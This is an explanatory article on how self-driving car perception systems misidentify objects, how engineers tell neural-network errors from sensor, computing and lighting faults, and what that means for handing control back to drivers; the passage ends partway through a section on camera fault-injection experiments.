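# Misidentification errors in autonomous vehicles: telling AI model errors from sensor and hardware faults, and handing control back to humans

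## How a self-driving car identifies objects and what can make it wrong

A self-driving car has cameras and other sensors, and software that turns their signals into steering and braking. The perception system is the part of that software that works out what is around the car. A misidentification occurs when the perception system misses an object, reports one that isn't there, or gets an object's class or position wrong. The error may come from the neural network that interprets the images, which is what people usually mean by "the AI". It may also come from a cracked lens, a corrupted number in the car's computer, or low sun shining into a working camera.

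These causes need different remedies. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, give three reasons to identify which component failed. The right response on the road may depend on it, designers can focus on the components that fail often, and regulators can trace responsibility after an accident.

### From light to brakes

When a white lorry crosses the road ahead, sunlight reflects off its side and into the lens of the car's forward camera. Behind the lens is a Bayer filter, a mosaic of red, green and blue patches that lets each pixel of the image sensor measure only one colour. The sensor turns the light into numbers, and an image signal processor then fills in the missing colours and balances the bright and dark areas. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) lists faults that can arise at each of these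 stages, before any AI processes the image.

The finished image goes into a neural network. Engineers set the network's internal numbers, called weights, by training it on images in which people had marked the vehicles, pedestrians and signs. The network typically outputs a list of boxes, each with a class such as "lorry" and a score between 0 and 1. The software then drops any box that scores below a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and the lorry's box scores 0.4, the software removes the lorry from the camera's list.

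Most developers add other sensors. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return, which gives a three-dimensional cloud of points. Radar does something similar with radio waves and also measures speed. It works in the dark and performs well in bad weather, but its picture is coarse. Popular Science's *Why are ‘driverless’ cars still hitting things?* gives the example of radar locating an object on the road without showing whether it is an old tyre or a living animal. Tesla has dropped radar from its driving system and relies on cameras alone.

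Where a car has several sensors, a fusion module merges their detections into one list. Fu, Seemann and colleagues (2024), in *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems*, describe fusion that gives the camera more weight in clear weather and the radar more weight in rain. The merging rule strongly affects how often the car misses an object. Suppose the camera misses a given lorry with probability *c* and the radar with probability *r*, and the two miss independently. If the car brakes only when both sensors detect the lorry, it fails to brake with probability 1 − (1 − *c*)(1 − *r*). If it brakes when either sensor detects the lorry, that probability is *c* × *r*. With *c* at 1% and *r* at 5%, the car fails to brake 5.95% of the time under the first rule and 0.05% under the second.

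The looser rule causes more braking for things that are not there. It also works less well on the road than in theory, because sensors rarely miss independently, and an odd shape or heavy weather can make both fail at once. The 2015 Tesla Model S used the strict rule. Its automatic emergency braking required the camera and the radar to agree, according to *ODI Resume* (2017), an investigation report from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator.

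Next, tracking software links the detections in successive frames into one moving object and estimates its speed, so the car can keep track of an object that the detector misses for a frame or two. A prediction module estimates where the object will go, a planner chooses a path, and a controller works the brakes. Every step must be quick, because a car at 110 km/h that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 67 metres to stop, and each half-second of delay adds another 15. Detecting a lorry two seconds late may therefore be no better than missing it.

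### Kinds of misidentification

A missed object is the most obvious kind of error. Popular Science describes a Tesla Model 3 that, with its driver-assistance system on, hit a deer standing in the road and did not brake. Sayan Mitra, an engineer at the University of Illinois, suggested that a small grey deer on grey tarmac had given the network very little visual information.

A self-driving car can detect an object that isn't there, often called a ghost, when radar waves bounce off several surfaces and return as if from an obstacle. It can also assign a real object to the wrong class. For example, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) describes an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the highway.

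Misjudging an object's position can be just as dangerous as misidentifying it, and a small misalignment is enough to cause this error. Some systems estimate distance from how far below the horizon an object meets the road. For a camera 1.5 metres above the ground, a lorry 80 metres away touches the road about 1.07 degrees below the horizon. If a knock tilts the camera by half a degree and the software does not correct for it, the lorry's estimated distance can rise to about 150 metres.

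A self-driving car can identify an object correctly and still make a bad decision because it fails to predict what the object will do. Fu and colleagues show a car that correctly detected and tracked a pedestrian but did not predict that the person would cross, so the human driver had to step in.

### Two standards: broken parts and unbroken ones

The car industry divides this territory between two ISO standards. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. It describes a chain with three links, whose definitions Possenti and colleagues reproduce:

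- A *fault* is an abnormal condition that can cause a part to fail.
- An *error* is a discrepancy between a computed or measured value and the correct one.
- A *failure* is the end of an intended behaviour because of a fault.

A flipped bit in a memory cell is a fault. The wrong weight that the network then reads is an error, and if the network stops detecting lorries as a result, that is a failure. Faults can be permanent, intermittent or transient. FAME's *Fault* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary that draws on ISO 26262, notes that intermittent faults can come from a component that is about to break down.

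The guidelines to ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), count a component's failure as a fault of the larger system that contains it, so the chain from fault to failure repeats at each level of the vehicle. They also note that faults with different causes can lead to the same failure at the vehicle level, which is why the cause is hard to diagnose. The standard doesn't cover the system's nominal performance, so it doesn't address cases where every part works as built but the car still fails to detect a lorry.

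ISO 21448 addresses that gap, under the name "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). Its central term is the functional insufficiency, which is either an omission from the specification, such as an uncommon road sign, or a limit on performance, such as the range of a sensor. An insufficiency can have no effect for years until some feature of the scene, called the triggering condition, activates it. The affected part then produces a wrong output that can lead to dangerous behaviour. ISO says this matters particularly for machine learning.

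The division is not clear-cut. ISO acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be read as systematic faults, meaning faults of design, but justifies the separate standard on the grounds that they need different measures. Researchers also use the terms loosely, and both Possenti and colleagues and Antonante and colleagues apply "fault" to cases in which nothing has broken. Both standards may also change. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) is due for revision, and a third edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* was still a working draft in March 2026.

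### Four causes, one missing lorry

Most kinds of perception error have one of four causes. Deliberate attacks are a separate subject with their own standard, ISO/SAE 21434.

| Cause | Mechanism | Visible symptom | Governing standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model error | The trained network receives sound data and runs correctly, but its output is wrong | A clear image and no fault code; the same image gives the same mistake every time | ISO 21448 |
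| Sensor fault | Damage, dirt, misalignment or malfunction corrupts the data | A blur, blotch or offset that stays in one part of the image while the scene moves; conflict with other sensors | ISO 26262 for damage, malfunction and misalignment; dirt arguably ISO 21448 |
| Computing fault | Hardware or software in the car's computer malfunctions, for example through a flipped bit or a stale frame | An object list that does not fit the image; the mistake may disappear when engineers run the image again | ISO 26262 |
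| Sensing limitation | Glare, fog, dust or poor contrast degrades the data from a healthy sensor | A washed-out or murky image that clears when conditions change | ISO 21448 |

Some problems in the sensor row are hard to classify. Possenti and colleagues treat mud and ice on a lens as environmental, which puts them under ISO 21448, although a driver or mechanic would see a camera that needs attention. They also accept that miscalibration from ageing may fall under either standard.

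In the first case, the picture of the white lorry is sharp and well exposed, but the network learned from photographs of vehicles seen from behind. The lorry's long, blank side across the road is an out-of-distribution input, meaning that it is unlike the training data, and the lorry's score stays below the threshold. Antonante and colleagues stress that such a network can give a wrong answer even when its code and hardware work without error.

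In the second case, the network would have detected the lorry easily, but a stone has cracked the lens, and scattered light covers the part of the image where the trailer is. In the third, the lens and network both work, but a software malfunction has frozen the camera feed. The network keeps processing a frame from one second earlier, before the lorry pulled out, and correctly identifies the road in that frame as empty. In the fourth, everything works, but the trailer is as bright as the sky behind it, so neighbouring pixels hardly differ and the network has no edge to detect.

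In all four cases, the planner receives a list of objects that does not include the lorry, so the car does not brake. A passenger could not tell which case had occurred.

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on drove into the side of a trailer crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. According to DW's *Tesla admits first self-driving auto fatality* (2016), Tesla said the camera failed to distinguish the white side of the trailer from the brightly lit sky, which would be a sensing limitation.

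NHTSA instead emphasised that the vision system classified targets using a large set of images of the rears of vehicles, in which the side of a trailer was not a "true" target. The radar was designed to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the car, and the lorry was crossing its path. On this account the miss was a model error, or more exactly a consequence of what the designers had built the system to recognise. The system was not expected to brake for crossing traffic, and NHTSA found no defect.

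Investigators at the NTSB, the US agency that examines major transport accidents, found no record that the car's automation had identified the truck. The sun was high and behind the car, and a witness said that glare was not a problem. This is evidence against the sun having blinded the camera, but not against poor contrast, since a sun behind the camera lights up a white trailer. Camera images of the truck would have helped settle the question, but the images that investigators recovered from the car's memory card came from an unrelated earlier event.

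### Why "was it the AI?" is a different question from "which standard?"

Both explanations of the Williston crash, the unfamiliar trailer and the bright sky, describe functional insufficiencies, although the first concerns a neural network and the second concerns light. ISO 21448 covers both model errors and camera glare, so the four causes do not divide into hardware under ISO 26262 and AI under ISO 21448. Retraining may fix a model error, while glare may require a different sensor or a ban on driving in such light.

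A hardware fault can also change the AI's output. A flipped bit in a neural network's weights does this, yet it is a classic random hardware fault. A newer document, ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the AI component as a whole instead. According to BSI's *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence*, its scope includes wrong outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements. Grouping these together is convenient for whoever builds the component, but an investigator still has to determine which of the three occurred.

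So the finding that no part was broken doesn't settle whether the AI was at fault. There is also no sharp line between a model error and a sensing limitation. A better network might have found the trailer's faint outline in the same image, so whether to blame the light or the model is partly a matter of choice. A rough test is whether a person can see the trailer in the recorded image. If so, the data were probably good enough and the model is the more likely cause. The test is rough because a person brings knowledge of the world to the image, and it can be used only if someone kept the image.

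### When there are no modules to inspect

An investigator of a modular system can at least check whether its object list includes a particular lorry. Some newer designs have no such list. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) describes end-to-end models, in which a single network maps camera pixels directly to a driving command. These systems are simpler, with fewer components, but *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) identifies their lack of interpretability as a significant challenge.

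If an end-to-end car fails to brake for the lorry, the network may not have represented the lorry internally, which corresponds to a missed object. Or it may have represented the lorry and still produced the wrong command, which in a modular car would be a planning mistake. Without an intermediate output, engineers have to probe the network's internal activity to find out which happened. Hardware causes remain separate in principle, since a cracked lens spoils the image before the network receives it. But the blurred boundary between missed objects and planning mistakes makes the software hard to fit into ISO 26262, which assigns safety requirements to components whose failure modes engineers can list.

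*Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) favours a compromise that combines learning across the whole system with distinct modules that people can interpret and debug. Even then, the planner may use the network's internal signals as well as the object list. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that public evidence for the safety of end-to-end driving still consists mainly of benchmark scores. It argues that practical systems will probably need a monitor, separate software that checks or constrains the learned planner while the car drives.

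### Who has to be ready to drive

When a car fails to detect a lorry, the consequences also depend on whether a person is watching the road. SAE International, an engineering association, grades driving automation from level 0 to level 5, and ISO 21448 uses the same scale. Three of these levels matter for handing control back to a human.

At level 2, the system steers and controls speed, while the driver must watch the road and be ready to step in at all times. Autopilot in the Williston car was a level 2 system. According to NHTSA's reconstruction, the driver should have been able to see the lorry for at least seven seconds before the impact.

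At level 3, the system monitors the car's surroundings while driving within limited conditions, such as on certain roads. The person may do something else but remains a "fallback-ready user", able to take over within a time that suits the other activity. A takeover request signals that person to resume driving. At level 4, also within limited conditions, the system must handle its own failures, stopping the car safely if necessary, and nobody on board has to be ready to take over.

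If ice covers a sensor, one of ISO's examples, the driver deals with it at level 2, the fallback-ready user at level 3 and the car itself at level 4. But at levels 3 and 4, the system can respond only if something in the car detects the ice. If a network gives a lorry a confidence score of 0.4 and drops it from the list of detected objects, the miss may trigger no warning, making it a silent failure. An attentive level 2 driver can still brake, but a level 3 user who is reading, which the rules may allow at that level, gets no request to look up.

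## The theory of diagnosis: when a car can work out what caused an error

Engineers divide the task of catching perception errors into establishing that there is an error (fault detection) and finding the component that caused it (fault isolation). Antonante and colleagues, who call isolation "fault identification", point out that solving it also solves detection. Solving detection doesn't solve isolation, because a car may have clear evidence of an error but no way to locate its cause.

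### Redundancy and residuals

Detection depends on redundancy, which means having two sources of information about the same quantity. Suppose the lidar measures the distance to a lorry as 60 metres and the camera estimates it as 75 metres. The 15-metre difference is called a residual. With perfect sensors it would be zero, but real measurements contain noise, so engineers choose a threshold and treat the check as failed when the residual exceeds it. Lowering the threshold catches more real errors but also causes more false alarms.

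The second source can also be a prediction from earlier measurements. If the lorry was 60 metres ahead half a second ago and the gap is closing at 10 metres per second, the lorry should now be 55 metres ahead. A camera estimate of 70 metres again leaves a residual of 15 metres. Engineers call this analytical redundancy. It is cheaper than another sensor, but the prediction is accurate only if its assumptions hold. If the lorry brakes at 7 metres per second squared during that half-second, the prediction will be wrong by about 0.9 metres even though nothing has failed.

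A single failed check cannot show which of the two sources is wrong, but a third source can help. If radar puts the lorry at 61 metres, both checks that involve the camera fail and the lidar–radar check passes, which suggests that the camera is at fault. The table gives the pattern for each fault.

| Wrong sensor | Camera–lidar | Camera–radar | Lidar–radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | pass | pass | pass |
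| Camera | fail | fail | pass |
| Lidar | fail | pass | fail |
| Radar | pass | fail | fail |
| Camera and lidar, by different amounts | fail | fail | fail |
| Camera and lidar, by the same amount | pass | fail | fail |

When the camera and lidar are wrong by the same amount, the sensors disagree in the same way as they would if the radar were faulty. A majority vote would then reject the radar, the only correct sensor.

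### How many faults the checks can identify

The theory behind such tables comes from a model that Preparata, Metze and Chien published in 1967 for machines with many processors that check one another. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) adapted it to perception systems. In the model, all the processors perform the same computation, and each compares its result with those of certain others to judge whether they are faulty. A working processor's verdict is always correct, but a faulty one's may be right or wrong. The full list of verdicts is called the syndrome.

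Their example has five processors in a ring: processor 1 checks 2, processor 2 checks 3, and so on until processor 5 checks 1. If only processor 1 is faulty, processor 5 reports it as faulty, and processors 2, 3 and 4 report nothing wrong. Processor 1 may or may not report processor 2 as faulty, but either way, no other single fault fits the syndrome.

With two faults, the method can fail. Suppose that processor 5 reports processor 1 as faulty, processor 2 reports processor 3 as faulty, and all the other checks pass. The faulty processors could be 1 and 3, or they could be 1 and 2, with processor 2 wrongly reporting a healthy neighbour. Both explanations fit the syndrome, so the method can't determine which is correct.

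A system of *n* units can identify any combination of up to *t* faults, whatever the syndrome, only if it meets three conditions:

- *n* is at least 2*t* + 1.
- At least *t* other units check each unit.
- For every whole number *p* from 0 to *t* − 1, any group of *n* − 2*t* + *p* units checks more than *p* units outside the group.

The ring has enough processors to identify two faults, because 5 = 2 × 2 + 1. But only one neighbour checks each processor, so the ring can identify only one fault. Adding comparisons between existing units can therefore improve diagnosis as much as adding units. A camera and a lidar alone (*n* = 2) cannot meet the first condition even for a single fault.

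### Diagnostic graphs

Unlike those processors, a car's perception modules do not all perform the same computation. Antonante and colleagues handle this variety with a diagnostic graph, which engineers build in four steps:

1. They list the modules, such as the camera-based detector, and the outputs, such as its list of obstacles.
2. They list the ways in which each can fail. Each failure mode *f* has the value 1 if it is active and 0 if it is not.
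3. They define tests. Each test has a scope, meaning the failure modes that it checks, and its result is a pass or a fail.
4. They add known relations, for example that a module has failed if its output is wrong.

The graph links each test and relation to the failure modes it involves. The method treats every module as a black box, so it works for both neural networks and conventional software. Engineers need to know the possible failure modes in advance, although they can add one labelled "unknown".

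The conclusions depend on how far engineers can trust the tests, for which Antonante and colleagues define four models:

- An *OR* test fails whenever at least one failure mode in its scope is active, and passes otherwise.
- A *Weak-OR* test works the same way, except that it may pass when every failure mode in its scope is active. This allows for two classifiers that learned from similar data and give the same wrong label.
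- A *Weaker-OR* test passes when nothing is wrong and may give either result when something is.
- A *Noisy-OR* test replaces these rules with probabilities.

In the Noisy-OR model, each failure mode has a detection probability *d* and a false-alarm probability *a*. The probability that a test passes is the product of (1 − *d*) for every active failure mode and (1 − *a*) for every inactive one. For example, a test of two failure modes, both with *d* = 0.9 and *a* = 0.05, fails 9.75% of the time when neither is active, 90.5% when one is active and 99% when both are. The 99% figure is too optimistic for a comparison between sensors, because two detectors that miss the same lorry agree, so the comparison passes.

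### Three ways to infer the fault

The simplest of their algorithms looks for the smallest set of active failure modes that could have produced the test results. Suppose two tests fail, one comparing the camera's obstacles with the lidar's and the other comparing the camera's obstacles with the fused list. If both are OR tests, five combinations of failures could explain the results. The smallest has two active failure modes, those of the camera-based detector and its output. The algorithm therefore selects the camera, on the assumption that a few faults are more likely than many.

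A second algorithm uses a factor graph, which assigns a probability to every combination of failures. For each combination, it multiplies the prior probabilities of the failures by the probabilities of all the test results given that combination, then selects the combination with the highest product. This lets it treat a failed test as a false alarm when the other evidence supports that. An exact search can be impractical in a large graph, so the researchers used an approximate method called belief propagation.

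They also trained graph neural networks to predict the active failures directly from the pattern of results. These networks need labelled examples of failures, and engineers cannot easily see why a network produced a given prediction.

The conditions for identifying *t* faults also apply to a diagnostic graph in which every test is a Weak-OR test of two failure modes. Antonante and colleagues also calculated how many active failure modes can always be identified in the obstacle-detection system from their experiments. With the same sensors, the limit is five for OR tests, three for Weak-OR tests and zero for Weaker-OR tests. The limit counts failure modes rather than broken parts, so one detector with one kind of error counts as two, because both the module and its output have failed.

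### Results in a simulated car

Antonante and colleagues tested the algorithms on version 7 of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, in a simulator. The simulated car detected obstacles with a lidar, a radar and a forward camera. The ten scenarios included an overturned truck, a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle and two turkeys on the road. Eighteen tests compared six pairs of outputs for three kinds of error: different numbers of obstacles, positions at least 2.5 metres apart, and different obstacle classes. The tests ran every 0.3 seconds and produced 1,650 diagnostic graphs, and the researchers used 165 of them in the final evaluation.

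They compared their algorithms with two simple rules. One marks every failure mode in the scope of a failed test as active. The other ranks the sources from most to least trusted (radar, the fused list, lidar, then the camera) and attributes each failed test to the lower-ranked source.

| Method | Isolation accuracy, outputs | Isolation accuracy, modules | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor graph | 96.72% | 83.03% | 76.67% |
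| Smallest set of faults | 93.69% | 83.18% | 89.09% |
| Graph neural network (GraphSAGE) | 96.46% | 81.97% | 76.67% |
| Fixed ranking | 94.65% | 85.61% | 89.09% |
| Everything in a failed test | 89.09% | 72.12% | 89.09% |

The factor graph was the best at finding wrong outputs, which matters most while the car is driving. The fixed ranking beat every algorithm at finding the faulty module, which matters more to designers and regulators. In this system, knowing which sensor usually fails was more useful than a sophisticated analysis of the test results. The simple rules also did better than the factor graph at detection, because they raise an alarm whenever any test fails, while the factor graph sometimes dismisses a failed test.

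A diagnosis method can have high accuracy and still miss many faults, because most failure modes are inactive most of the time. In the hidden-pedestrian scenario, the factor graph was 88.71% accurate on modules when it combined two consecutive sets of tests, but it found only 20% of the module failures. The smallest-set method found 75% of them.

Some features of the experiment probably inflate the results. The researchers split the samples at random, so a test sample could come from 0.3 seconds before or after a training sample. About half of the training samples contained a failure, a far higher share than in normal driving. When errors are rarer, a larger share of alarms are false. For example, if errors occurred in one sample in a thousand, and a monitor caught 90% of them but raised a false alarm in 10% of healthy samples, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real. The researchers had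 not yet tested the method on data from real roads.

They also staged a scenario absent from the training data, a deer crossing in front of the car. The radar detected the deer but the camera did not, so the test comparing them failed, and the factor graph correctly identified the camera's miss. The first alarm came 7.19 seconds before the collision, and the car needed 1.4 seconds to stop from its speed of about 30 km/h. Over ten runs in different light and weather, the warning came 7.54 seconds ahead on average, with no false alarms and an isolation accuracy of 93.75%. The calculation typically took under a millisecond.

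### From the faulty channel to the cause

In the deer scenario, the diagnosis was that the camera channel had missed an obstacle. It did not show whether the lens was dirty or the network had never learned to recognise deer. The experiment labelled a module as failed whenever its output was wrong, so a sensor fault and a model error would have received the same label.

To separate causes within a channel, engineers need a comparison in which only one possible cause differs. If two computers run the same network on the same image and produce different results, the cause is a computing fault. If two different networks disagree about one image, at least one of them has probably made a model error. If one network finds the lorry through one camera but not through the camera beside it, a sensor fault becomes more likely, although the slightly different view may also have changed the network's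 output. Each comparison can miss errors caused by something its two sides share. Engineers can make similar comparisons by replaying recorded images after a crash, but the results come too late for the car to use.

A monitor can also look for a clue that is much more probable under one cause than under the others. Suppose the lidar reports a lorry and the camera does not. Given this disagreement, let the illustrative prior probabilities be 0.1 for a camera blocked by mud, 0.8 for a model error and 0.1 for a false lidar return. The monitor then finds that the patch of image where the lorry should be has not changed for 30 frames, although the car is moving. A blocked camera would leave the patch unchanged with probability 0.9. Under a model error or a false lidar return, the camera is clean, and the patch would stay unchanged with a probability of only 0.05, for example because the road ahead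 is featureless.

Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the matching likelihood and divides by the total, which here is 0.135.

| Cause | Prior | Likelihood of an unchanged patch | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked camera | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.090 | 0.67 |
| Model error | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.040 | 0.30 |
| False lidar return | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.04 |

A blocked camera has gone from an unlikely explanation to the most likely one, but a model error is still quite possible. This uncertainty hardly affects the decision to brake, because both explanations imply that the lidar is right, so the probability that the lorry is real is about 0.96. The uncertainty matters more to the mechanic, who has to decide whether to clean the lens or send the images to the people who train the network.

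If radar also detects the lorry, a false lidar return becomes very unlikely, but a blocked camera stays 2.25 times as likely as a model error, because radar would detect the lorry in both cases. Evidence to distinguish these two causes would have to come from the camera itself, for example from a dirt detector.

The result also depends heavily on the priors. If blocked cameras cause 2% of disagreements and model errors cause 88%, the probability that the camera is blocked, given the same clue, is only 0.27. Reliable priors are hard to obtain because, as Possenti and colleagues find, the data behind most diagnostic models are heavily biased towards bad weather and contain few hardware or software faults.

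Bayes' rule also divides all the probability among the listed causes, even if the true cause isn't listed. Possenti and colleagues model a silent camera failure as the last good frame repeating endlessly, which would also leave the patch unchanged. A monitor could detect this by checking whether the rest of the image has frozen too. Collecting 30 frames of evidence at 10 frames per second also takes three seconds, during which a car at 110 km/h travels about 92 metres.

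### When both sensors fail together

Everything so far relies on a disagreement, which fog can remove by lowering the contrast of the camera image and scattering the lidar's laser light. In the fog model that Possenti and colleagues use to corrupt lidar data, the strength of a return is multiplied by exp(−2*σr*), where *r* is the distance and *σ* is 3.912 divided by the visibility. At 100 metres' visibility, a return from a lorry 60 metres away keeps less than 1% of its strength. They present the model as a simple way to set severity, not as a prediction of the lidar's range, but it shows how quickly the signal can fade. If the camera and lidar both miss the lorry, their lists of obstacles match and the check passes.

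Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Suppose, for illustration, that each of two sensors misses a lorry 1% of the time in clear air and 50% of the time in fog, and that 1% of driving takes place in fog. Each sensor then misses 1.49% of lorries overall. If the misses were independent, both sensors would miss the same lorry about 0.02% of the time. In this example the figure is about 0.26%, roughly twelve times as high, and nearly all of these double misses happen in fog.

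Fog affects radar much less than cameras and lidar, so a radar that detects the lorry restores the disagreement between sensors. But this is also the pattern from the first table in which a camera and lidar that are wrong together make the radar look faulty. A system that goes with the majority of sensors would reject the radar's detection as a ghost. A system that gives radar more weight in fog could reach the right answer, provided it has other evidence of fog.

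Something similar happened in the deer scenario, even though the view was clear. As the car drew closer, the deer left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's, and for a few metres neither the lidar nor the camera detected it. No test failed, so the alarm stopped while the deer was still in the road. Antonante and colleagues suggest a test that takes account of time, since a deer that has just left one sensor's view has probably not vanished. This would help only if a sensor had already detected the object, so it would not help with a lorry hidden by fog from the start.

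Combined faults are also hard to isolate. Possenti and colleagues give the example of a lidar with an unsteady scanning mechanism, which in fog can produce shifting gaps in the point cloud. The gaps resemble normal variation in the scene, so they may not cross any diagnostic threshold. Sensor fusion can make diagnosis harder, because software that reduces the weight of a degraded sensor can keep the final list of obstacles correct without determining which sensor is failing or why.

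### One camera and its confidence score

A car with a single forward camera has no second view to compare its images with. It can still check each image against earlier ones, for instance to see whether a tracked lorry has jumped sideways. But if the network never detected the lorry, there is no track to check.

The network's own confidence score cannot separate the causes of an error, because it is a single number computed from the image. Mud, fog or an unfamiliar trailer could each lower a lorry's score to 0.4. If that score is equally probable under all three causes, Bayes' rule leaves their prior probabilities unchanged. In *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems*, Han, Taheri and colleagues (2025) make the same point about reliability tests in general, noting that two different causes can trigger the same test and lead to a wrong diagnosis.

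The score also depends on the suspected component. A network can be confident and wrong, and if a flipped bit has corrupted its weights, the score comes from the same corrupted network. Out-of-distribution detectors have a related problem, because a muddy image may differ from the training data as much as a strange vehicle does. Antonante and colleagues therefore treat a network's estimated uncertainty as just one more test in the diagnostic graph, and the test fails when the uncertainty exceeds a threshold.

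### Predicting what each fault would look like

Han and colleagues propose a way to diagnose faults without a second sensor. Their counterfactual method predicts what the test results would be if a particular fault were present and compares these predictions with the actual results. It replaces the second sensor with a model of how each fault affects the images.

The method starts with a list of hypotheses, one for a healthy system and one for each fault. For each hypothesis, it predicts the probability distribution of several reliability tests, such as the number of visual features in the image or the number of pixels that stay still. The predictions take account of the robot's position and motion, because a low feature count may be alarming in front of a detailed surface and normal in front of a blank one. After each new set of results *r*, Bayes' rule updates the weight *w* of every fault:

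new *wᵢ* = *wᵢ* × P(*r* | fault *i*, movement *u*) ÷ the sum of the same product over all faults

In the passive version, the robot carries on as usual and the weights change as results arrive. In the active version, the robot also chooses movements that make the faults easier to tell apart. For example, when the camera turns, a smear on the lens stays in the same place in the image, while a dark patch on the object moves across it.

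To choose a movement, the method calculates how much the results predicted under each fault would differ from those of a healthy system and from those of the other faults. It measures both differences with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Their sum is the movement's "effective information" for that fault. A search algorithm looks for the movement with the most effective information, giving more weight to likelier faults and subtracting a penalty for straying too far from the planned path.

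Han and colleagues tested the method on a simulated single-camera spacecraft flying close to an asteroid. The faults were unwanted rotation of the camera, a broken lens that filled part of the image with random pixels, and a region where extreme lighting left few visible features. They compared the passive and active versions against fixed thresholds and random movements.

Every method, including the fixed thresholds, isolated severe faults within 0.4 seconds of onset, but only the active method succeeded on mild ones. The passive version failed to diagnose the mild rotation, and the thresholds' performance varied with the scene. Random movements did worse than chosen ones, so the benefit came from selecting informative movements and not from movement alone.

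The broken lens corresponds to a sensor fault and the extreme lighting to a sensing limitation, so the experiment separated two of the causes that matter for cars. It did not include model errors, because the simulated system tracked known points on the asteroid and had no neural network that could misclassify an object. To add model errors, engineers would have to predict how a network behaves on objects unlike its training data, which is much harder than simulating a broken lens.

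The method also assumes that only one fault is present at a time, so fog combined with a dirty lens would violate this assumption. A car has less freedom to move than a spacecraft because it must stay in its lane among other vehicles, and a manoeuvre that would reveal a smear on the lens may be unsafe when the smear could be hiding a lorry.

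## Experiments that damage sensors and computers on purpose

In fault injection experiments, researchers add a chosen fault to clean recordings or a driving simulator and measure how recognition or driving changes. They run the same scene with and without the fault, so they can attribute any difference to it, whereas crash investigators have to work back from the outcome to the cause.

Researchers can add the fault to the image, the network's stored weights or the finished list of objects. In most published work, they add it to the image.

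### Twenty-six ways for a camera to fail

Ceccarelli and Secci (2020), in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, began with a failure modes and effects analysis, a standard engineering method for listing how each part of a product can fail, why, and with what effect. They analyzed the five parts of a car's forward camera and identified 26 failures.

| Part | Examples of failures | Typical effect |
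|---|---|---|
| Lens | Cracks, dirt, raindrops, condensation, lost focus | Altered image |
| Camera body | Water or salt inside, electrical overload | Often no image |
| Bayer filter | Filter stops working | Wrong colours |
| Image sensor | Dead pixels, banding, dust on the chip | Spots or lines |
| Image signal processor | Skipped correction of noise, colour fringes or lens distortion; total failure | Altered image, or none |

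The list includes flare and rain, which are sensing limitations if the camera works properly. Ceccarelli and Secci found a known remedy for nearly every failure, such as heated lenses against ice, but no design that addressed all the failures.

An analysis of this kind normally ends by ranking the failures by risk, which combines each failure's likelihood and harm. Ceccarelli and Secci had no credible data on likelihood, so they left out the ranking and measured the harm.

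### What the damage did to six object detectors

The researchers wrote software that reproduces the failures in ordinary photographs, with 130 different settings. Some settings paste a picture of cracks or dirt over the image, while others blur it, darken it or blacken individual pixels. They left out failures that produce no image at all, because a detector would have nothing to process. A dead camera is also comparatively easy for the rest of the car to detect.

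The photographs came from KITTI, a public collection recorded from a car in Karlsruhe. Four of the detectors used one camera and two used a stereo pair, in which the researchers damaged only one camera. They measured how well each detector found cars using average precision. A detector that accepts low-scoring boxes finds more real cars but reports more false ones. Average precision summarises this trade-off by averaging the share of reported boxes that are correct over 40 levels of the share of real cars found. A box counted as correct only if it overlapped the marked car by at least 70%.

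The table gives the range of scores across the four single-camera detectors.

| Damage | Settings tested | Average over settings | Worst setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 86–89% | – |
| Dirt on the lens | 36 | 84–88% | 74–78% |
| Cracked or scratched lens | 16 | 82–87% | 60–72% |
| Raindrops on the lens | 5 | 67–74% | 21–41% |
| Colour fringes left uncorrected | 4 | 10–31% | 1–14% |

Dead pixels did little harm. Five hundred of them, scattered at random, lowered the most affected detector's score from 88% to 84%. Condensation and ice could do severe harm, depending on how much of the image they covered.

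The worst results came from a seemingly minor failure, in which the image signal processor stopped removing colour fringes. These fringes appear because a lens bends different colours by slightly different amounts. With the fringes left in, the single-camera detectors lost most of their ability to find cars. The stereo detectors, which also estimate each car's position in three dimensions, fell from 71% and 58% on that task to below 10%.

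Removing the effect of the Bayer filter made the colours wrong and pushed most detectors below 10%, but one stereo detector lost only three points on the ordinary task. None of the six was trained on altered colours, so the loss depended on the network as well as on the broken part.

These results complicate the rough test of checking whether a person can see the missed object in the recorded image. At one blur level, a person could still recognise the vehicles, but no detector scored above 60%. An investigator who looked at such an image might blame the model when the actual fault was an out-of-focus lens.

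Small differences in the scores mean little, because all six detectors did slightly better on some damaged images than on clean ones. A black vertical line even raised one stereo detector's three-dimensional score from 58% to 63%. Four detectors scored 0% when the processor failed to reconstruct the colours, but this result is partly an artefact of the simulation, which doubled the image's width and height. Some of the programs could not handle the new size.

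### From worse recognition to worse driving

A lower detection score does not show whether a car will crash, so Ceccarelli and Secci tested 17 of the settings in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, where a trained network steered using a single forward camera. They ran each setting 150 times in a town with 50 other vehicles and 30 pedestrians. Including the runs without damage, they completed 2,700 runs, or about 80 hours of simulated driving.

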